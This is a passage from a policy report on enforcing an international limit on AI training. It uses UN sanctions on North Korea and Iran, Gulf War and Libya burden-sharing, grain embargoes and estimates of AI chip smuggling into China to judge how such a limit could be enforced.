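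In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work outside the UN. Russia can't veto the team's reports, which have already included evidence of Russian and North Korean military cooperation. But the team's members are countries that already enforced the sanctions. The Council had urged every state to cooperate with the old panel, whereas China and Russia can ignore the new team.

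### Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to keep the veto from blocking enforcement. The deal lifted UN sanctions, but any of the major powers in it could complain that Iran was seriously breaking its terms. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under this arrangement, known as *snapback*, a veto could block continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

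Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, among other things. But Russia and China say the move was illegal and the resolution behind the nuclear deal expired on 18 October 2025, which in their view closed the matter. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation saying this.

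The restored sanctions came with a panel of experts, but it never began work because the Council never reached the consensus needed to appoint its members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the push that followed to revive the Council's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to keep the panel for another year, although eleven of the fifteen members voted for it.

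Both sides have a case. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) quotes an American diplomat who said the proposed panel of experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China's representative blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 deal and for attacking Iran twice during negotiations. A government that has left an agreement is in a weak position to demand that others help enforce it.

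By October 2026 states disagreed about whether UN sanctions on Iran were still in force. Britain told the General Assembly that they were, and that they bound every member state, as *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports. Russia treated them as void, as did China, by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States was pressing for a new monitoring body. The United States was also punishing Iran's trading partners under its own laws. Inspectors could not verify what had become of Iran's 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

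Snapback legally restored the sanctions despite the objections of two permanent members, but the country whose trade mattered most could still refuse to apply them.

### When the defector has a veto

The United States and China are among the states most likely to train a forbidden AI, and both have vetoes, so the Security Council could not order sanctions against either. It could act against a smaller country only if no permanent member chose to protect it, and the cases of North Korea and Iran suggest that a permanent member can begin protecting a country years after sanctions start.

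The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness, since it can act only if Washington and Beijing both agree. Two vetoes would still block action less often than five. If each country with a veto supported action in 80% of cases, independently of the others, two would agree 64% of the time and five only 33%.

Without a veto, an AI body could at least reach a decision. It could publish evidence against a superpower and authorise sanctions before a training run finished. A smaller state that broke the limits could not count on a powerful friend to block the vote. Barring only the accused state from voting would not be enough, because its friends could still use their vetoes, as Iran's case shows.

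Not counting an accused state's vote would risk losing the states that matter most. In October 1931 the League counted Japan's vote, so the Council could not give its demand legal force. In February 1933 the League did not count it, so the Assembly condemned Japan, and Japan left. The United States or China might never join a body that could rule against it. The members would then have to enforce the limit without that country's market or chips, and probably while facing its retaliation. Hathaway and Patrick add that small coalitions outside the UN can move quickly, but may weaken universal rules and institutions whose expertise and legitimacy states will need later.

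Fear might make up for part of this loss. Abyssinia was far away, and most members felt safe whatever happened there, whereas a runaway AI would threaten them all. But a superpower would be much harder to pressure than Italy was, and even against Italy the members avoided the measures most likely to hurt it.

The veto does less harm if governments separate finding the facts from punishing the offender. The IAEA's board has no veto, so it could find against Iran even though Russia and China objected. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, with permanent funding and a mandate that continues unless members vote to end it. The drafters should make inspection the default, because a veto protects whatever is already in place. If the North Korea panel had had such a mandate, Russia might have been unable to close it.

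Under snapback, sanctions returned after a government complained. An AI agreement could go further and impose penalties automatically when an inspectorate finds a violation. Governments would not need to vote, but each would still have to make its own firms comply. Small members would take the same risk as Yugoslavia, so they would need compensation agreed in advance and paid from a fund that already had money in it.

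## How was the cost of the 1991 Gulf War and the 2011 Libya campaign shared?

Governments came closest to creating such a compensation fund during the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council authorised the war but did not specify who would pay for it, and other countries ended up covering almost 90% of the extra American spending. When the Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, each participating country paid its own costs, and most NATO members sent no aircraft.

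### The accounts of the Gulf War

The United States supplied about 540,000 of the coalition's nearly 800,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare* (Weitsman 2010). Saudi Arabia provided about 50,000 and Britain about 45,000. The White House budget office put the incremental cost to the United States at $61.1 billion. This covers spending beyond what the same forces would have cost in peacetime, on such things as fuel, ammunition and transport, but not what the United States had already spent on building those forces.

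By May 1992 the United States had received $53.7 billion in cash and services from its allies, leaving about $7.3 billion for it to pay, according to MEES's *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn* (1992). Five governments gave more than 99% of the money, according to a breakdown that Weitsman reproduces from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress.

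| Contributor | Cash ($ billion) | Goods and services ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 12.8 | 4.0 | 16.9 |
| Kuwait | 16.0 | 0.04 | 16.1 |
| Japan | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| Germany | 5.8 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Others | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All | 48.1 | 5.7 | 53.7 |

The cash went into the Defense Cooperation Account. According to GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), the Pentagon invested it in US government securities until it was needed and could transfer it only to authorised accounts. Private citizens also sent $688,000. The Gulf states gave food, fuel, water and transport. Japan bought American computers and vehicles for the troops, and Germany supplied vehicles that detect chemical weapons. The Pentagon often had to estimate what these contributions were worth, so the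 cash figures are more reliable than those for goods.

Donors made most of their pledges before the fighting ended in February 1991 and paid much of the money afterwards. They had paid 94% of the total pledged by mid-November and almost all by the following spring. This is encouraging for an AI coalition, whose members might fear that their partners would stop paying once the danger had passed.

Countries that had lost trade by joining the embargo on Iraq waited longer for their money. The European Commission and 24 governments pledged about $16.1 billion to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and others, according to GAO's *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991). By October 1991 they had delivered only $10.6 billion, about two-thirds, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). Part of the delay may have been administrative, since development aid usually moves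 slowly. But a small country that cut off chip supplies to a state breaking the AI limits would be in Jordan's position, and could not press for promised money as hard as Washington could.

The embargo also lasted until 2003, long after the donors had lost interest. Many Turks came to believe their country had never recovered its losses. A chip embargo could last for years too, so a supplier should ask for yearly payments rather than a lump sum.

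### Why the donors paid

Bennett, Lepgold and Unger (1994), in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, compared five explanations for how much each country contributed. Collective action theory predicts that the largest state will contribute most and smaller ones will free-ride. Balance-of-threat theory predicts that the countries Iraq endangered will contribute most. The alliance-dependence explanation predicts that states relying on American protection will contribute when Washington asks. The other two explanations are domestic, and concern how freely a government can act against its own public and parliament, and which officials prevail in its internal debates.

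Collective action theory fits the United States, which had the largest economy and sent two-thirds of the troops, but it fits the Gulf monarchies much less well. Kuwait is tiny, yet it gave roughly two-thirds of its pre-war annual output, mostly from its overseas investments. The threat from Iraq easily explains this, because Iraq had occupied Kuwait and might have attacked Saudi Arabia and the Emirates next. Kuwait was also the only donor that would get its own country back.

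Japan is the most informative case. Iraq did not threaten it, and the United States would almost certainly have fought without its money, so explanations based on collective action and on threat both predicted a small contribution. Japan gave $10 billion. Bennett and colleagues conclude that its behaviour fits dependence on the United States, though they caution that Japan's heavy reliance on American protection made it the easiest place to find such an effect. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Tokyo paid the full cost of keeping them there. Within days, Japan raised its total offer from $1 billion to $4 billion.

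Germany was in a similar position, having just reunified with strong American support. Weitsman cites Terasawa and Gates, who conclude that intense American lobbying led both countries to pay more than their own benefit from the war justified.

Domestic politics seems to explain the form of help better than the amount. Japan's government tried to send its forces in non-combat roles, but parliament shelved the bill in November 1990. German leaders read their constitution as barring combat outside NATO's area. Both governments sent money instead. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had much more freedom and sent 33,600 troops, although many Egyptians disliked fighting fellow Arabs alongside Western armies. Disputes between officials mattered less. The French defence minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, opposed even tightening the embargo into a blockade, but France fought and he resigned.

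Haesebrouck (2018), in *National Behaviour in Multilateral Military Operations*, reviewed four later books on coalition warfare and found that they support most of these conclusions beyond the Gulf War.

The money probably also helped the American government go to war. James Baker, then Secretary of State, recalled that one of the strongest arguments against the war was that the country could not afford it. By his account, the UN's approval overcame the political objections in Congress, and collecting money from allies, which he called "doing the tin cup", overcame the economic ones. The Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47, so a few senators worried about the expense could have stopped it. However, President Bush had sent troops to Saudi Arabia before most of the pledges arrived, so the money made it easier to continue the operation but did not start it.

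### Paying countries to join

The United States also paid some of its partners. Henke (2019), in *Buying Allies*, used archives and interviews to study seven large military operations, from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia, and found such payments in all of them. This doesn't show how many coalition partners are paid overall, because Henke chose prominent cases and both sides usually try to keep the deals secret.

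Henke calls the states that care most about an operation *pivotal states*. They recruit the others and provide most of the money. Some payments are deployment subsidies, which cover transport, equipment or soldiers' allowances. Others are political side deals unrelated to the mission's cost, such as debt relief or a trade agreement. Rwanda had its own reasons to send peacekeepers to Darfur but needed about $20 million in American equipment and transport. Weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Bulgaria supported, the US Commerce Department granted Bulgaria the "market economy" status it had sought for years.

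Subsidizing partners' troops is often cheap for the pivotal state. During the Vietnam War, South Korean soldiers cost the United States $5,000 to $7,800 each per year, compared with about $13,000 for an American. Subsidies for partners averaged about $17,000 per soldier per year in Iraq from 2003 to 2006 and about $85,000 in Afghanistan from 2010 to 2015. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and the later averages include many soldiers whose governments received nothing.

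Side deals with coalition partners can be expensive. The United States forgave Egypt $7.1 billion of debt for joining the Gulf War coalition. That was more than $200,000 for each soldier Egypt sent, although Egypt might never have repaid the full debt. Syria received about $2.2 billion and an easing of American sanctions. During the Korean War, after South Africa threatened to withdraw, it was able to buy jet aircraft for $5,447 each instead of $58,000.

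Partners can charge so much because a government that is visibly recruiting shows how badly it wants help. An AI coalition would be especially vulnerable to this. If a leading state announced that a training run could kill everyone, every airfield owner and chip supplier would know that it would pay almost anything for their help. It would do better to negotiate standard rates before anyone defected.

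Offering money also doesn't always win a country's cooperation. Before the 2003 war, Washington offered Turkey a package that included a choice of a $4 billion grant or a $34 billion loan in return for letting American troops cross its territory. The Turkish parliament refused on 1 March, less than three weeks before the invasion. Australia and New Zealand asked for no payment for fighting in Vietnam.

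Compensation can be hard to tell from a bribe. Henke describes more than $16 billion collected for members of the Gulf War coalition. This seems to be largely the money that GAO describes as aid to countries hurt by the embargo. Turkey lost income when it stopped Iraqi oil from crossing its territory, but the United States also needed its air bases. A coalition that wants its payments to look fair could publish a formula based on lost trade, so that hard bargaining wouldn't change what a supplier receives.

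### Libya

On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Ten members voted in favour, and Germany, China, Russia, India and Brazil abstained. The United States led the first phase and flew 212 of the first 336 sorties (individual flights), according to *Pentagon Tallies Coalition Actions in Libya* (Parrish, 2011). NATO took command on 31 March, and European aircraft then carried out most of the strikes.

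The number of countries involved fell sharply as the work became more dangerous.

| Level of involvement | Countries |
|---|---|
| Approved the NATO operation | All 28 members, including Germany |
| Flew aircraft | Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Turkey and the United States, plus the non-members Jordan, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates |
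| Flew strike missions | Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States |

A NATO factsheet (2011) lists the countries that flew, and the Atlantic Council's *National Composition of NATO Strike Sorties in Libya* lists the eight that flew strike missions. Norway, one of those eight countries, brought its jets home on 1 August, before the campaign ended, and Britain sent four more to help fill the gap.

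In June 2011 Robert Gates, the retiring US Defense Secretary, complained that NATO had split into "members who consume security and those who produce it". According to Voice of America, he said that every ally had voted for the Libya mission but fewer than half were taking part. But Gates also said that many of the absent allies lacked the necessary forces. Germany had a large air force, so it is a clearer case of unwillingness. But it doubted that the war was wise, and it later supplied bombs to allies that were running out, so even Germany was not simply free-riding.

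Small countries joined large ones in the bombing of Libya. Saideman (2011), in *New Patterns in NATO Burden Sharing*, estimated that by August 2011 France had flown about a third of the strikes, the United States 16%, Denmark 11%, and Britain, Canada, Italy and Norway about 10% each. Saideman combined figures from different dates and counted bombs for Denmark but missions for others. The British figure looks much too low. Ritchie, in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, counts 2,100 British strike sorties over the whole campaign, more than a fifth of NATO's total of about 9,700. Even if Denmark's and Norway's true shares were half of Saideman's estimates, these two countries of about five million people each would have done far more than their size would suggest.

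Haesebrouck (2017), in *NATO Burden Sharing in Libya*, used qualitative comparative analysis to try to explain which countries took part. This method scores each country on several conditions and looks for combinations that go with taking part. Left-wing governments joined if they had useful forces to offer and either valued the American alliance highly or had no election coming soon. Right-wing governments joined only if the crisis threatened their own interests or the operation could not succeed without them.

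The method can fit almost any pattern when there are so few countries and so many possible combinations, so the differences between left and right may not hold elsewhere. The condition about being needed is more plausible because it agrees with the volunteer's dilemma, in which a state is more likely to act when it can't count on another to do so. An AI coalition could use this by giving each member a task that no other member covers.

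Each country paid for the forces it sent to Libya, as is usual in NATO, and there was no collection to share the cost. Volunteering therefore cost more than staying at home. According to AINonline's *NATO Airpower Costly But Effective Over Libya* (2011), the United States had spent $820 million by late August and had sold its allies $220 million worth of weapons, fuel and technical help. France spent about €300 million and Britain about £212 million. Most members sent no aircraft, even though the sums were small enough for rich governments to absorb and no NATO airman died in combat. This suggests that even fewer would join an operation against a defector that can hit back.

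The European effort also depended on the United States. Aspenia Online's *Assessing NATO's experience in Libya* reports that a NATO assessment found allies relied too heavily on American precision weapons, reconnaissance and aerial refuelling. Several middle powers bombing a distant data centre would probably face the same shortages, and would have to do without American help if the data centre were in the United States.

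The fight against Islamic State followed a similar pattern a few years later. More than sixty partners joined the American-led coalition, but only a handful carried out air strikes, as Haesebrouck observes in *Democratic Participation in the Air Strikes Against Islamic State*. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that enough states in an AI coalition would be willing to act.

### What money can't share

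Donors could reimburse the United States for the fuel and ammunition it used in the Gulf War, but they could not share its casualties. About 150 Americans died in combat, while Japan and Germany, both donors, lost nobody. Iraq also chose its targets regardless of who was paying for the war, and fired about 40 missiles at Israel, which was not in the coalition and had agreed, at Washington's request, not to retaliate.

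In the earlier example, an operation costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of five governments. Suppose the 30 consists of 20 in expenses and 10 in deaths and other harm from retaliation, all borne by the government that volunteers. If the other four repay 88% of the expenses, as the allies did in 1991, the volunteer still bears 12.4, which is more than the 10 it gains, so it won't act. If the four pay 6 each, every government comes out 4 ahead, but the volunteer then receives 24, which is 4 more than it spent.

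The others would therefore have to pay for the risk as well as the expenses, and voters might see that as profiting from war. Even in 1991, when the allies paid less than the full cost, the Wall Street Journal warned in a headline that the United States might "reap windfall". The volunteer's citizens might object more strongly to accepting money for their soldiers' lives. Promises to rebuild what retaliation destroys, or to help defend the volunteer, would probably be easier to accept than a fee.

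Other countries can also take on work after the operation. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, the United States flew more than 29,000 of about 38,000 sorties, but Europeans then provided 56% to 70% of the peacekeepers, according to Weitsman. After a strike on a data centre, governments that had stayed out could supply the inspectors who make sure nobody rebuilds it, although the country that carried out the strike would have to trust them to turn up.

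The larger difficulty is finding donors. The countries that paid in 1991 were either directly threatened by Iraq or dependent on American protection. Loss of control over AI would threaten everyone, so no country would have as specific a reason to pay as Kuwait did. If the United States led the enforcement, countries that depend on it, such as Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, might again find it hard to refuse. China protects far fewer countries and could not collect nearly as much if it led the enforcement. If the United States itself broke the limits, its allies' dependence would give them a reason not to fund anyone who tried to stop it.

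A coalition without a dominant leader would need a fixed formula instead. NATO uses one for its common budgets. In 2000, the United States paid 25%, Germany about 20% and Luxembourg 0.1%. But those budgets totaled only $1.1 billion, about a fiftieth of what the Gulf War donors gave, and no alliance has yet shown that its members will accept a formula for sums as large as a war or a long embargo would require.

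## How do third countries and firms undermine sanctions and chip controls?

A coalition can compensate a country for the trade it gives up in an embargo, but will struggle to match what the country could earn by breaking it. An embargo leaves its target short of goods, so the target pays more to anyone still willing to sell, as Italy did for oil in 1935. Smuggled AI chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

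*Sanctions busting* is trade or aid from third parties that makes up for what sanctions cut off. The political scientist Bryan Early notes that the harsher the sanctions, the more a third party can earn by trading with the target. A supplier government that fears the defector has some reason not to sell, since its own sales could undo an otherwise complete embargo, but a trading company with a few hundred chips to sell will hardly consider that risk.

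### Busting for profit and busting through aid

*Busted Sanctions* (Early 2015) examines more than 60 years of American sanctions and finds that third countries undermine them in two ways. Some trade with the target for profit. Others give it aid at their own expense because they want the sanctions to fail, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba.

Countries that bust sanctions for profit are often allies of the sanctioning state. In an earlier study of 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990, Early found that the sanctioning state's close allies were more likely than other states to bust them. The web textbook *Sanctions Enforcement* quotes Early's explanation that allies cooperate when it costs them little and use the alliance as cover when they can make a lot of money. Typical trade-based sanctions busters included Britain, Canada and Japan. Those that used aid tended to be wealthy ideological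 opponents of the United States, such as the Soviet Union, China and Venezuela.

Both kinds did a lot of damage. Early wrote in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant support of this sort. The support may not explain all of those failures, because a government with powerful friends is probably harder to coerce anyway.

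A coalition enforcing an AI limit can outbid or penalise a country whose firms sell chips to a defector for money. But compensation is unlikely to change the mind of a country that supplies the defector out of hostility to the coalition, because that country has already accepted a loss. If the United States led the enforcement, China could let the defector train its model in a Chinese data centre, and the United States could offer its own data centres if China led.

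### Why a bigger coalition can do worse

Several studies had found that sanctions work no better, or even worse, when more countries join. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, looked for the reason in sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. In more than half of them the sanctioning country had no help from others, and only about one in eleven involved significant cooperation. The broadest coalitions accounted for 56% of the target's trade on average, compared with 18% for countries acting alone, so they should have had much more leverage.

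Drezner found that targets conceded less as more countries joined the sanctions, unless an international organisation had called for them or enforced them. He found little support for the idea that this happens because countries look for partners only in the hardest disputes, or because partners can agree only on rigid demands that leave the target no room to compromise.

Drezner's statistical model scores the target's concessions, with higher scores for bigger concessions. Other things equal, its coefficients imply a score of about −0.6 for a country acting alone, −2.4 for a broad coalition with no organisation behind it, and −0.1 for a broad coalition that has one. A broad coalition therefore does much worse than a single country unless an organisation backs it, and even then its gain over the single country is small and well within the margin of error. The comparison also holds constant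 how much the sanctions hurt the target, so it leaves out the extra economic damage a coalition can do, which is the main reason to form one.

Drezner blames the failures on *backsliding*, in which governments join the sanctions and later openly drop out. A target that expects this will wait rather than give in. Smuggling does not seem to explain the failures. Larger coalitions hurt the target more, which would not have happened if private traders had been quietly replacing the lost goods.

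Other grain exporters undermined the American embargo of 1980, a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina pulled out, and by April it had signed a five-year supply deal. Australia and then Canada began selling more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

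None of these governments approved of the invasion, and Argentina had joined partly because it thought everyone else wanted to. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin calls this a contagion effect, in which each country has more reason to join as others do. It can produce a large coalition whose members care little about the sanctions, and once one member leaves, the others have less reason to stay.

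An organisation can slow such a collapse by paying wavering members, letting each see that the others are holding firm, and giving leaders an excuse to resist lobbies at home. In the 1993–94 dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without the UN, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents. A UN decision would have made it easier to defy that association. Leaving a UN embargo also damages the UN, which a government may need for other things.

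This is encouraging for a treaty with a permanent council, but the evidence is modest. Only 24 of Drezner's cases had an organisation's backing, and organisations may choose to back coalitions that are already solid. UN sanctions on Yugoslavia in 1992 leaked so badly that the Security Council admitted after six months that they weren't working. In a typical week, more than a thousand loaded trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia. A defector could also wait out a coalition more easily than the Soviet Union could, because it needs the coalition to break down only once before its training run ends.

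Martin advises a leading state to bear costs that other governments can see. A country that gives up its own sales shows that it is serious and won't drop the sanctions after its partners have joined. The Reagan administration did the opposite. It resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union, which helped American farmers, and then in 1982 pressed European governments to give up contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline, which they refused to do.

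Washington has a similar problem with chips. It wants the Netherlands to keep its best lithography machines from China, yet it has loosened its own controls on Nvidia's second-tier H200. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that only about 40,000 H200s have arrived there since December 2025. Even so, a Dutch minister who has to explain lost sales to voters will notice how many chips the rule allows.

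### How many chips reach China?

American controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022 and are the closest thing yet to an AI embargo. Very few chips got past them in their first year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China in 2023 (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 did so in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

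Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 *H100-equivalents* into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The smuggled total is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

The estimate combines two approaches. One adds up the chips that have allegedly gone missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each seems to sell. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both approaches rely heavily on reporting by the same few newspapers. The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch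 AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but says it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics provide a separate way to look for smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold gap is large. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the investigative non-profit C4ADS, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These were worth only $13.4 million, which suggests that little of the trade appears in public records.

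Tighter controls seem to have made smuggling more attractive. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China over the next three months, and that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the ban was lifted in July. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single episode and smuggling was already growing.

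The transit countries fit Early's account fairly well. Singapore is a close American partner and Thailand a treaty ally, and neither gains anything obvious from slowing Chinese AI. But unlike Argentina, which openly dropped out of an embargo, their governments never joined one. Selling these chips is not illegal inside China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does most of the policing, and it had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

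### Prosecutions, and Nvidia's defence

Prosecutors have begun to respond. In early 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million. One of them, the head of a cloud company called Aperia, has pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. The indictment alleges that Super Micro employees sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China, though it states outright only that $510 million worth arrived. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimates, notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received the servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre power, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

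The case with the largest political consequences concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres at Washington's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia has since said that it located substantially all of the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The dispute affects estimates of total smuggling because Megaspeed accounts for more than a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's share went to China.

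On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. It was his first public admission of this after years of denial, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler, and that the diversion happened after computer makers had built the chips into servers. Asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, he said inspectors got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

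Nobody has shown that Nvidia broke the law. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*). Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this three days later, while the chair of the House committee on China said Huang was not credible (Stanciuc (2026), *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). But the department had not formally investigated Huang before he was reinstated as chief executive in November. Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) reports that Blanche relied on investigations of Super Micro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was not a target.

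The Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Justice Department then took over the investigation, so this may have been an ordinary transfer between agencies. Other members of an AI coalition would want to know whether it was routine or a concession to Nvidia, because a government whose largest company profits from chip sales has a reason to overlook violations.

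If Nvidia is telling the truth, that is more worrying for an AI limit, because it means a manufacturer can obey every rule and still lose track of tens of thousands of chips. A manufacturer's duties largely end once it sells to a customer that looks respectable.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China. Megaspeed installed many of its servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, which used them over the internet. Grunewald explains that until the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026, this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

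Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 leaves out rented chips. Ownership can be just as hard to police. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in the United States have Chinese owners.

For a coalition enforcing a limit, a rented chip is much less dangerous than a smuggled one. It stays in a known building, in a country that can send inspectors or cut the power. A treaty that monitored every large cluster would cover it automatically. The danger is that the host country ignores a violation to keep the rental income. A defector could then train its model there and copy it home before the coalition persuaded the host to act, and cutting the power would achieve little by then.

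### How much leakage could an AI limit survive?

The chips already smuggled into China would be enough for about six frontier training runs at once, using Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips per run. They are spread among many owners, though, and a run needs thousands in one place or closely linked. This dispersal offers limited protection, because the alleged Super Micro diversion alone came to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

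Far fewer chips could undermine a strict limit. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would take about a month to reach the cap of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 16 chips that the draft lets people keep outside monitored sites would take about five years.

How long a leaky embargo lasts depends on how fast better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous run needs. Suppose a country starts with no AI chips, a dangerous run needs 100,000 today, and every smuggled chip goes to a single project. The table shows how long the country would take to collect enough chips with no progress in methods and at the low and high ends of the range that Barnett cites.

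| Chips smuggled each year | Number needed stays the same | Number needed falls threefold a year | Number needed falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 years | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 1,000 | 100 years | 3.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 1,000 years | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |

With threefold progress, cutting smuggling tenfold gains only about a year and a half. Restrictions on AI research would gain far more time, if they worked. Without them, a limit could probably hold for only a few years, and only if no single defector smuggled in more than about a thousand chips a year. Smuggling into China was around that level in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it reached about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025.

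These figures apply best to a country that has few chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that China already has around two million H100-equivalents, so even a perfect embargo would not prevent a forbidden training run there. The present controls are also an unusually weak test of what chip controls can achieve, because one government imposed them and left the policing to an underfunded agency, while the transit countries had little reason to help. There ought to be much less smuggling under a treaty whose members counted every chip as it left the factory.

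Detection would also have to be much faster. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, and Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. According to the Super Micro indictment, servers reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors filed charges ten months later. A defector could finish a training run in that time. Nvidia has developed software that reports where its chips are, which could reveal diversion within days, but Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

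## Can secondary sanctions and export rules that reach abroad make other states enforce?

Singapore and Thailand never promised to keep American chips out of China, and they gain little from policing their own traders. The United States has two tools that don't depend on such a promise. *Secondary sanctions* penalize third-country firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned target. *Extraterritorial export rules* apply one state's export controls to goods made and sold abroad. Both put pressure on companies, so a country's banks and factories may enforce the restrictions even if its government would rather leave that to others.

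### Iran's oil and Russia's suppliers

A bank in Seoul usually pays a Brazilian supplier in dollars through an account it holds at a bank in New York. Ordinary American sanctions on Iran cover payments that pass through that account. Under secondary sanctions, the US government can also cut off the account because the Korean bank handled an Iranian payment in won that never passed through the United States.

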